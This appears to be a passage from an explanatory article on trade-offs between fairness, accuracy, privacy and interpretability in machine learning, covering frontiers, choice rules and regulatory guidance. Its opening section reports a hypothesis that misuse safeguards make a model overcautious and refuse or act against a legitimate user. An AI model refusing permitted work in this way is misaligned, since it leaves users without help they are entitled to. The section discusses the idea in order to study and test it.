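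### Whether safeguards can cause misconduct

Training a model to resist misuse could also make it disobey legitimate users, though this worry is more speculative. Simeon Campos, writing as simeon_c, suggested this in November 2026 in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, after an AI system refused to do what his co-founder wanted. He thinks that making a model resist determined attackers gives it something like paranoia about any subject close to the forbidden ones, and that the model may then act against its user.

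This is a hypothesis drawn from one incident, which could have had other causes. Campos proposes testing it by giving models tasks that range from close to cybersecurity to clearly unrelated, and measuring whether misconduct rises as the tasks get closer. He also suggests comparing safeguards trained into a model with separate filters, which he expects to do less damage. He tentatively prefers removing most cybersecurity safeguards and keeping the filters for biological risks, though he acknowledges that this would give less skilled attackers more help. The case for it therefore depends on experiments that he was still asking developers to run.

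## How to test whether a trade-off can be avoided

When a fix improves one value and worsens another, the loss may be unavoidable, or it may come from the method, the data or badly chosen settings. For example, tuning alone recovered most of the performance that some private classifiers had lost. To find out whether a loss is avoidable, a developer can measure every relevant value on the same models, try many settings, and discard any option that is worse than another on one value and no better on the rest. The developer can then look for a change that improves one of the remaining options on some value without making it worse on any other.

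### Measuring every value on the same models

A developer needs to score each model on every relevant value, including those the fix was not meant to affect. If one team reports only its model's fairness and another reports only its model's accuracy, the results don't show whether a single model can be both fair and accurate. The same applies to different measures of one value. *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework for Complex Fairness Objective Landscapes* (2024) reports a test in which, among the most accurate fifth of models, the best models on one fairness measure did much worse on another. A search that included both measures found models between these extremes.

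The scores also need to cover each subgroup, because overall accuracy can stay nearly constant despite large changes for small groups, as it did in Suleymanov and colleagues' tests of bias corrections.

### Tracing the frontier

Testing a method at one setting doesn't show how much of one value must be given up to gain more of another. Most fairness methods have no parameter for controlling this balance, according to *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024), so developers rerun them with many settings to see what balance each produces. A penalty for unfairness is easier to vary systematically. Sharma and colleagues proved that, when fairness means equal approval rates, penalty multipliers between zero and the larger group's share of applicants cover the whole frontier. If two groups are equal in size, the developer never needs a multiplier above 0.5.

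Comparisons between methods can mislead if the methods start from different models. Suppose one team's correction takes a model from 90% accuracy to 87%, and another team's takes a weaker model from 86% to 85%. The first result looks better, although the first correction lost three points and the second lost one. A method that removes only half the gap between groups will also look as if it loses less accuracy than one that removes the whole gap.

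In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) removed both errors by roughly undoing each method's correction, which let them compare the underlying models too. In thousands of evaluations on tabular data, no method they could run beat simply taking the most accurate model and adjusting its predictions to equalise error rates across groups. This adjustment is a useful benchmark because if a new method loses more accuracy than it does, the extra loss is caused by the method itself.

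### Discarding dominated options

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) states that a developer can discard every option outside the frontier without losing the best one. This holds for the options' true error rates, but a developer has only estimates. If a model gets 87% of 1,000 test cases right, the margin of error is about two percentage points, and for a subgroup of 100 it is about seven. A model that appears dominated by one percentage point may therefore be the better one. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, show that the errors caused by limited data affect groups unequally, and work out how to divide a sample between groups to limit their effect.

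Choosing the best of many models also makes the chosen model look better than it is. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* gives an extreme example. A rule that approves exactly those who repaid in one dataset and everyone in a second has perfect accuracy on the first and no disparity on the second, but would be useless to a bank. The remedy is to choose the model on one set of data and report its results on another. The same paper reports doing this with up to 100 retrained models on the Adult census data. On average, trying more models reduced the disparity on new data with no loss of performance, although the chosen model became less likely to be the best of those tried.

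### Moving the frontier

The remaining options show a trade-off among the models tried so far. Better data, another kind of model or a more targeted fix might still produce a model that outperforms them.

To test whether too little data is the problem, a developer can retrain on a quarter, a half and all of the records. If the loss shrinks as records are added, collecting more would probably reduce it further. To test whether the method is the problem, the developer can compare the models with an estimate of the best possible frontier. *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* did this on three standard datasets and, like Sharma and colleagues, found that common fair classifiers fell well short of that frontier.

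| Step | Evidence of a real conflict | Evidence that it is avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the same models | The loss recurs in retrained models and on new data | The loss is within the margin of error |
| Try many settings | Every setting that improves one value worsens the other | Tuning restores what was lost |
| Discard dominated options | Several options remain, each best at something | One option beats all the others |
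| Try to move the frontier | The models already reach the estimated limit, or nothing tried improves on them | New data, another model or another fix beats the old frontier |

### Why a failed search proves little

Only a proof, like those about unequal base rates, can establish that no better model exists. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* shows that deciding whether a less discriminatory and equally useful model exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But this is a weak reason not to look for one, because someone who knew the statistics of the whole population could quickly find a model very close to the best one.

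The paper also shows when unequal base rates force a loss of accuracy. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants have base rates of 60% and 40%. A perfect model selects 600 people from one group and 400 from the other. Equalising these numbers requires at least 200 errors, so the best model that selects equal shares classifies 1,800 of the 2,000 applicants correctly, or 90%. Any model that is no more than 90% accurate can therefore be replaced by one that selects equal shares and is at least as accurate.

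If a company's model is 80% accurate, this calculation refutes the claim that its disparity is mathematically inevitable. It does not show that the company could build the alternative, because it relies on knowing everyone's true outcome. A developer who has searched for a better alternative and found none can only describe what the search covered, so that others can judge whether it was thorough.

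### Interpretable models and accuracy

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls the belief that accurate models have to be opaque a myth, particularly for structured data, meaning tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as age or income. An interpretable model is simple enough for people to follow how it reaches a prediction. An opaque model with a separate explanation does not qualify, because the explanation may misdescribe the model.

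Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A program learned a short list of rules from Florida records that predicts arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The three rules had similar error rates to COMPAS and leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff enter 1% of answers wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error. However, COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand, so its failure to beat three rules is weak evidence of what complex machine learning can do.

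The organisers of a 2018 contest on credit data asked for opaque models with explanations, but interpretable models performed just as well, and one won a prize. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions significantly.

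Rudin argues that if a dataset allows many models of about equal accuracy, which is called model multiplicity, at least one of them is probably simple. Finding it can take a lot of computing and expertise, so a developer who tries only a quick, crude interpretable model may wrongly conclude that interpretability requires giving up accuracy. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are on the same task.

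Later tests mostly support this view, provided the interpretable model is a good one. *XNNTab* (2025) compared several models on seven datasets using macro F1, a score with a maximum of 1. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, trailed XGBoost, an opaque combination of many decision trees, by 0.015 to 0.616. A neural network designed to be interpretable came within 0.02 of XGBoost on six datasets and trailed it by 0.064 on the seventh. A developer who had tried only logistic regression would have greatly overestimated how much performance an interpretable model must give up.

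The best recent opaque models for tables, which are trained on many other tables and can make predictions on a new one without retraining, are still slightly more accurate than interpretable models. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) used such a model to find past cases similar to each new one, then fitted a simple weighted sum to them. This method was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the opaque model over 386 evaluations, but it beat CatBoost, another strong opaque method, in 266 of them. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports a loss of at most 0.12 points against a comparable opaque model, with predictions that show how much each past case counted. In both methods, an opaque model still determines which cases are similar, so part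 of the reasoning stays hidden.

Interpretable models lose more performance on some datasets than on others. Generalised additive models (GAMs) calculate a separate contribution for each feature and add them up. A basic GAM cannot represent a drug that helps young patients and harms old ones, because it gives the drug the same contribution for everyone. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs perform worse where such interactions between features dominate, though they remain competitive on many tabular datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, found that methods that explicitly search for very compact models took much longer to train.

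Simplicity can also harm small groups. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that GAMs using only a few features can miss patterns and be unfair to rare subpopulations, so interpretable models need the same subgroup tests as other models. The paper also found that equally accurate GAMs can contradict one another, which means a readable model may still describe the world incorrectly.

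### Why text and images are harder

Rudin's argument relies on features that are meaningful on their own. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a short rule about a few pixels would be neither accurate nor informative. An image model therefore has to build its own features. Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture, such as the head or throat, with typical parts from training images. These networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks they were based on, but harder to train. They show which parts the network matches, but not fully why.

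In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI directly traced the frontier between interpretability and performance in language models. They trained small models on Python code and forced most of the models' weights (the parameters that connect parts of a network) to be zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit (part of the model) that could do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The circuit for choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark had only nine connections. Another calculated how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over the whole text, so the researchers correctly predicted that long lists would make the model get the nesting depth wrong.

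With the total size fixed, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler and the model less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. The trade-off at a given size can therefore be avoided by using a larger model, but these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the leading models. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still reported that they needed far more computing, and that it was difficult to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

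### Conflicting demands for stability

Trying other models at random is a slow way to find a more targeted fix. Binkyte and colleagues suggest starting from what each value requires to stay the same:

| Value | What changes | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Someone's protected attribute | Treat the person the same |
| Privacy | One record in the training data | Behave almost the same |
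| Robustness | The population, place or equipment | Predict about as well |
| Explainability | An input | Respond predictably if the input is relevant, and ignore it otherwise |

On this account, trade-offs arise when the demands conflict with each other or with accuracy, and a causal diagram can show which links to cut.

They illustrate this with 6,000 invented patients in three hospitals. The model predicts who will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge, and age group is the protected attribute.

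| Path | Meaning | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Age → lab results → readmission | Age affects health | Allowed |
| Age → insurance type → readmission | Insurance stands in for age | Disallowed |
| Age → readmission | Direct effect of age | Disallowed |
| Hospital → readmission | Hospitals have different policies | Allowed |
| Hospital → measurement artefact | Equipment or record-keeping leaves a trace that does not affect readmission | Ignored |

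In the equations that generate the data, one age group's lab results are 0.8 units higher on average, and each unit adds 1.5 to a readmission score. The allowed path from age through lab results therefore adds 1.2. The direct effect of age adds 0.2, and an insurance type that is more common in that age group adds 1.5.

Adding noise to every feature for privacy greatly reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still partly infer patients' insurance type from their lab results, since both depend on age. The noise did make predictions fairer, because the model relied less on insurance type.

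With a blanket fairness penalty on the difference between the age groups' average predictions, the model almost stopped using insurance. But the penalty did not separate the effect of insurance from that of lab results, so it also weakened the legitimate medical signal. Accuracy fell, and the model relied more on the meaningless artefact.

The causal model used only lab results and the hospital, leaving out age, insurance and the artefact. It scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. A method that used only partial causal knowledge, trained on data from more hospitals, did best on a hospital that was not in any model's training data.

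### What the simulation leaves open

Much of the causal model's success comes from how Binkyte and colleagues set up the test, as they partly acknowledge. They measured explainability as the share of the variation in predictions that came from lab results and the hospital, so a model with no other inputs automatically gets a perfect score. They measured fairness by changing a patient's insurance type and privacy by trying to infer it, so removing insurance from the model's inputs helps with both. They did not test membership inference, where they expect differential privacy to do better.

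The gain in accuracy is also suspect. Insurance and age affect readmission in the invented data, so removing them loses information. Only the causal model received the hospital as an input, while the others had to infer it from the artefact, so the comparison was unequal, like those that Cruz and Hardt criticised. Giving every method the hospital would show how much of the gain came from cutting the disallowed paths.

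Dropping the age and insurance columns may not even cut those paths completely. Lab results are correlated with both, so a model without the columns will partly use lab results as a proxy for them, much as a bank's model can use districts as a proxy for ethnicity. The fairness measure holds lab results fixed, so it would not detect this.

In practice, developers seldom know the causal diagram. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt tested models restricted to causal features on 16 real tasks, including hospital readmission, where they judged only five of 46 features to be clearly causal. In every task, models that used all the features were at least as accurate as the restricted models, both on familiar data and in new settings such as other places or populations. On seven tasks, the restricted models mostly predicted the most common answer. Programs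 meant to discover causes from data seldom found any, and one listed the number of weeks someone had worked as a cause of unemployment.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the relationship between many of the supposedly causal features and the outcome had changed between settings. This suggests that Nastl and Hardt had misclassified those features or that the data lacked other important causes. In a small simulation, Machlanski and colleagues showed that a causal model does better when the non-causal correlations reverse in the new setting, and worse when they hold. The dispute is about robustness, so it does not settle whether causal diagrams help with fairness or privacy. But it does mean a developer should test a causal model on data from a new place before assuming it will hold up there.

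*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) argues on theoretical grounds that a policy satisfying a causal definition of fairness can be dominated by another policy that would serve everyone's preferences at least as well. A causal fix therefore needs the same comparison as any other option.

Binkyte and colleagues concede that some tensions will remain. Stronger privacy often makes a model less useful, and people may object to using a factor even when it does cause the outcome. The diagram in their simulation shows that insurance affects readmission, but the researchers had to decide for themselves whether a hospital may use insurance to predict it.

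## How to choose when a trade-off remains

Once a developer has discarded every dominated option, any two that remain are each better than the other on at least one value. The developer can measure these options more precisely, but someone still has to decide how much of one value to give up for another.

### Four rules for choosing

Suppose a developer scores three models from 0 to 1 on privacy and usefulness.

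| Model | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 1 |
| R | 0.45 | 0.45 |

No model dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto frontier.

One common rule is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. If privacy has the weight w and usefulness has 1 − w, then P totals w, Q totals 1 − w and R totals 0.45. At least one of w and 1 − w is always 0.5 or more, so R never has the highest total. A developer who tried every weight to find the frontier would find only the two extremes, P and Q, and might conclude that no compromise exists. The penalties described earlier for equal approval rates avoid this problem because that frontier does not bend inward like this one.

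Defenders of weighted sums can reply that choosing between P and Q by coin toss gives an average of 0.5 on both values, which beats R. That is a good answer only when the average is all that matters. If each person needs both values at once, the coin toss leaves everyone with either a useless model or no privacy. Adding the square roots of the scores instead would select R, with a total of 1.34 against 1 each for P and Q. The choice therefore depends on the scale as well as the weights, and the developer has to choose both.

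A second rule sets a minimum standard for each value. Only R passes if the minimum is 0.4, and no model passes if it is 0.5, in which case the developer has to find a better model or give up the project. Near the minimum, a small difference can decide whether a model passes. If several models pass, the developer needs another rule to choose between them.

Strict priority puts one value first and uses the others only to break ties. If privacy comes first, the developer has to choose P, even though P is useless. The developer would also have to choose a model scoring 0.51 on privacy and 0 on usefulness over one scoring 0.50 and 0.90. Strict priority makes more sense when the first value is a requirement that several options can fully meet, such as compliance with a law.

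The fourth rule, maximin, compares people instead of values and chooses the best outcome for whoever is worst off. If the two columns showed the benefit to two groups, maximin would choose R, because its worst-off group gets 0.45 and the other models give one group nothing. Levelling down gains nothing under this rule, since taking from the better-off group does not raise the minimum. But maximin would also prefer R to a model that gave one group 0.44 and the other 1.

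### Five ways to organise the decision

In their 2024 paper, Sanderson and colleagues reviewed five approaches that a development team could follow:

1. **Choose a dominant value.** The team picks whichever value seems most important, perhaps because it is cheapest to implement or because a regulator requires it. This takes little effort but leaves no room for compromise.
2. **Reduce a specific risk.** The team identifies a possible failure and estimates its likelihood and cost. It then gives up some of another value to prevent the failure, and adds safeguards to limit the damage. A bank might collect customers' face images to stop impostors, for example, and then protect the images with extra security. The estimates may be wrong, and the safeguards may not make up for the loss.
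3. **Map the effects during design.** The team lists the possible models and types of data and notes how each affects every value. In one illustration, a neural network makes a bank's login system 5% more accurate but harder to explain, and adding face images to voice recordings makes it 10% more accurate but less private. With many options, the diagram becomes hard to read.
4. **Rank the options by a weighted score.** The scores can cover practical matters, such as a model's complexity, and philosophical positions, such as egalitarianism. It is hard to express a degree of egalitarianism as a number.
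5. **Balance principles, as in medical ethics.** The team works out what each principle means for its project and checks any trade-off against six conditions.

The first approach is a form of strict priority, and the fourth is a weighted sum that could never select R. The third shows the options but does not choose between them. Sanderson and colleagues thought none of the five would suit every organisation. They recommended using several to look for conflicts at the start of a project, set priorities, and record the reasons for each decision.

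### The six conditions in a hospital

The six conditions come from Beauchamp and Childress's textbook of biomedical ethics. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which people with HIV will develop a dangerous lung infection. It has records of 10,000 patients, all with HIV, so membership inference would reveal a patient's diagnosis. The hospital is considering differential privacy. It expects to use the model on 1,050 people who will develop the infection, 50 of them from a small ethnic group. In the invented results below, the last column shows how many training records an attack detects at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

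| Training | Infections predicted, most patients | Infections predicted, small group | Training records detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 84% | 300 |
| Private, ε = 8 | 88% | 76% | 20 |
| Private, ε = 1 | 80% | 54% | 10 |

Compared with ordinary training, an ε of 8 would leave 280 fewer records open to detection and miss 24 more infections, 4 of them in the small group. The unequal loss in the example follows the pattern that researchers have often measured in private training. The hospital can check the proposal against each condition:

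1. **There is a stronger justification for the value that takes priority.** Exposure could cost a patient a job or a relationship, and nobody can undo it. A missed infection could kill. The case for privacy is therefore stronger if doctors can still treat the infection once symptoms appear.
2. **The plan has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose.** Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn from the model, but it does nothing to stop the theft of the records themselves. The guarantee also has to cover whole patients, because an ε of 8 per visit would mean 40 for a patient with five visits.
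3. **No alternative is morally preferable.** If only the hospital's own doctors will use the model, the hospital can keep it on its own computers and hide the exact scores. This would make an attack much harder without missing any more infections. The option disappears if other hospitals are going to download the model.
4. **The loss is no greater than the purpose requires.** Reducing ε from 8 to 1 would miss another 91 infections and leave only 10 fewer records open to this attack. The formal guarantee would be far stronger, but the hospital would need a specific reason to want it.
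5. **The hospital minimises the harm that remains.** Doctors could review low-scoring patients from the small group themselves, and the hospital could tell them how often the model misses infections in each group.
6. **The hospital treats everyone affected impartially.** The small group loses 8 percentage points and other patients lose 2. Impartiality may not require equal losses, but the hospital should ask whether it would accept a loss of 8 points for most of its patients.

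Private training fails the third condition if the model stays inside the hospital. If other hospitals will download the model, an ε of 8 could meet all six conditions, depending on how the hospital judges the first. Sanderson and colleagues point out that developers can apply the conditions conscientiously and still disagree. A team that wants the greatest total benefit would weigh the 24 missed infections against the 280 exposed records. A team that follows maximin might decide that a patient who dies of a missed infection is the worst off, and choose ordinary training no matter how many records it exposed.

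### When values share no common scale

Missed infections are hard to compare with exposed records because the two are not amounts of the same thing. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies his view to AI and concludes that no set of weights for such values is correct. To select one option from a frontier, a system has to use an implicit weight, break the tie arbitrarily or defer to human judgement.

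The main argument for Berlin's view is that when neither of two options seems better, slightly improving one may not make it the better option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates this with Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary would make the legal career better, but it does not seem to. Similarly, suppose the hospital finds that neither ordinary nor private training is better overall. If the private model then turned out to predict one more infection, the hospital might still not think it the better choice. In that case the two options were incommensurable, meaning that neither was better and they were not equally good.

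Philosophers disagree about what this argument proves. Some think one option is better but we cannot tell which. Others think "better" is vague, like "bald", and has borderline cases. Ruth Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* separates several of these possibilities. Chang holds that such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. For example, Mozart and Michelangelo seem to be on a par in creativity. She argues that they are still comparable by imagining a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and she thinks one small step along the series could not make a comparison impossible, so he must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

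If Berlin or Chang is right, a weight can express a choice without measuring anything. Engineers who design self-driving cars often combine safety, comfort, progress and energy use in one formula and set the weights by testing. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, notes that nobody claims these weights are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk. The hospital's choice also implies a weight. If it prefers ordinary training to an ε of 8, it accepts 280 more exposed records to avoid 24 missed infections, or about 12 records per infection. That ratio reflects the hospital's priorities, and no experiment could show that it is correct.

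Some weights can still be better than others. Wang points out that incommensurability is a relation between options, not between values. Two options can both be on a frontier even when the choice between them is obvious, as with preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake. Likewise, the hospital doesn't need a common scale for health and privacy to reject the stricter budget, an ε of 1, if it thinks 91 missed infections are clearly too many for the added privacy.

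For close options, the encyclopedia gives Wlodek Rabinowicz's definition of parity, under which two things are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. Two hospitals could then choose differently without either being mistaken. But a serious choice still calls for reasons. Wang thinks someone can pick arbitrarily between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, while a coin toss seems unfitting for Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. People can often settle such a choice by deliberating until they form a preference. If a clinic's patients would stay away for fear of exposure, the clinic has a reason to put privacy first that an emergency department may lack. The hospital can also compare the implied figure of 12 records per infection with the figures implied by its other decisions. If it accepted a very different figure elsewhere,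 it should be able to explain why.

These reasons matter most to the people the choice leaves worse off. If the hospital chooses private training and the model misses a patient's infection, the hospital cannot truthfully tell her that the facts required that choice. It owes her an explanation of what it gave up and why, along with the practical help described under the fifth condition. She should also have a way to challenge the decision. The Australian government's AI principles, reproduced by Sanderson and colleagues, require this when a system significantly affects someone. The hospital should also reconsider the choice periodically, since better methods may remove the conflict. She could accept all of this as fair treatment and still think the hospital chose wrongly.

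### Who should decide

Developers often decide by default, because they choose the settings. Sanderson and colleagues warn that, without an organisational policy, the result can depend on individual team members' knowledge, preferences and biases. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organisations not to leave these issues to engineers. In *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?*, the ICO also holds senior management accountable. It expects someone suitably senior to sign off trade-off decisions, according to its audit toolkit, *Data protection by design*.

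Managers have the authority to decide, but they also have a financial interest in the outcome, since a fairness correction can reduce profits. Regulators have less to gain, but they do not know the details of each system, so they can only set general limits.

The people affected know best what an error would do to them. The ICO says organisations must, where appropriate, seek and record the views of the people whose data they will process, or of their representatives, unless there is a good reason not to. Good reasons include commercial confidentiality, security and disproportionate effort, so a reluctant company would have little trouble finding one. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests consulting affected communities as far as the organisation's own risk tolerance requires. In both cases the organisation still makes the decision. Letting those affected decide would also be difficult,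 because they disagree with one another. In a vote of the hospital's patients, the majority could easily impose the larger loss on the small ethnic group.

US policy on donated livers suggests one way to divide the work. Sharing livers over longer distances gives the sickest patients a better chance wherever they live, but transport takes time and can damage the organ. One possible rule ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. Suppose one patient has an urgency score of 38 and is 800 km away, and another has a score of 33 and is 100 km away. With a penalty of one point per 100 km, the nearer patient ranks first, by 32 to 30. With half that penalty, the sicker patient ranks first, by 34 to 32.5.

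Wang describes how Bertsimas and colleagues used historical records to simulate hundreds of such policies. Their plots of deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and the severity of the cases treated showed which policies were dominated by others, and they left the choice among the rest to policymakers. This approach also partly answers the worry in *The Specification Trap* that having humans judge every decision would not be practical at scale. People choose a rule once, software applies it to each organ, and people can change the rule if they dislike the results.

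The people who draw the frontier still have a lot of influence because they choose what to measure. If the researchers had not measured regional access, a policy that served one region badly could have appeared to dominate a fairer one. The people affected therefore need a say in choosing the measures, before there are any results to vote on.

### What official guidance asks for

The ICO's guidance explains how to comply with data protection law, while NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) says that analysis can reveal a trade-off and its extent but not how to resolve it. It adds that the choice depends on the values at stake, and that organisations should be transparent about it and able to justify it. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists the practical steps.

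| | ICO | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Before building | Show that there is a problem, that AI is a sensible solution, and why less risky alternatives would not do | Decide whether AI is appropriate and whether to go ahead |
| What to weigh | The organisation's interests against the likelihood and severity of each risk to individuals | Benefits and costs, including non-financial costs, in light of the organisation's tolerance for risk |
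| What to record | Each trade-off, how the organisation assessed it, why it adopted or rejected technical approaches, and the reasons for its priorities | Benefits, costs, methods of measurement, and any risks it will not or cannot measure |
| Who checks | An independent approval process | Outside assessors, or internal experts who did not build the system |
| If the balance fails | Be ready to halt deployment | Adjust the system, reduce the harm or remove the system |

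Most of the ICO's requirements belong in a data protection impact assessment, a document that the law requires before any high-risk use of personal data. The ICO expects the vast majority of AI systems that use personal data to count as high-risk. If an organisation cannot sufficiently reduce a high risk, it must consult the ICO before it starts using the data.

The ICO also warns against relying on mathematics alone. Differential privacy may measure how likely it is that someone could identify a person from a dataset, but not how sensitive that identification would be. In the hospital example, ε would be the same if the records concerned sprained ankles instead of HIV. The ICO adds that an organisation still has to justify its choice when it cannot put numbers on the values involved.

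Many organisations buy their AI systems, so the supplier has already decided how to balance the trade-offs. The ICO tells buyers to evaluate those trade-offs independently. For example, if a CV-screening tool needs more information about each candidate than an employer can justify collecting, the employer should either ask the supplier to change the tool or find another supplier.

Organisations can rule out illegal options before weighing the rest. The ICO does not expect them to eliminate all risk, but they must always comply with data protection law, even when breaking it would make a model more accurate. They therefore cannot collect more personal data than their purpose requires. Equality law can exclude a model that reproduces past discrimination, and US lenders, as described earlier, could not use race or sex to decide who gets credit. These laws set minimum standards and usually leave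 several options open.

Professional ethics can narrow the choice further. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, advises developers to avoid fairness corrections that randomise predictions in clinical tasks such as scoring the severity of an illness. Such a correction might equalise error rates between groups, but it could by chance give different scores to two patients with identical symptoms.

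Both sets of guidance are changing. In December 2026, NIST (2026) asked for public comments on a draft of the SI ("super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to its current framework. In the UK, ICO (2026) listed a code of practice on AI among its priorities for 2026/27. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the code will be statutory and will also cover automated decisions.

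### Choices that the frontier leaves out

A frontier includes only the options that someone thought to compare. Critics such as Ben Green argue that talk of trade-offs can therefore hide more important choices. Analysts who study a single decision, such as whom to investigate for welfare errors, tend to treat the institution around it as fixed, which makes a conflict between measures of fairness look inescapable. Changing the institution could make the conflict matter less. For example, if a wrong flag led to a phone call about a missing document instead of a home visit, unequal rates of wrong flags would still be unfair, but much less harmful.

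A. Feder Cooper and Ellen Abrams argue that research on this trade-off wrongly assumes that fairness and accuracy are opposed, and that researchers can measure both without regard to history. If a bank's past decisions were discriminatory, a model's accuracy in reproducing them is not a benefit to weigh against fairness.

A wider comparison can address much of this criticism. The city could score the phone-call policy, a larger staff and no model at all on the same measures as its candidate models. It could also check the labels before treating accuracy as a benefit. Rejecting a model has drawbacks too, as when Amsterdam returned to its biased caseworkers. A city that hopes to reform its welfare system still has to decide whom to investigate in the meantime.

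The criticism still partly holds because the comparison is usually made by a team hired to build a model, which can choose between models but can seldom change welfare policy. By the time the team has a frontier to present, the organisation has already spent money on the project and may be reluctant to stop. The ICO advises organisations to start the impact assessment at the earliest stage of a project, and NIST puts the first decision about whether to go ahead before the detailed measurements. At that stage, an organisation can still choose a different policy without abandoning a finished model.
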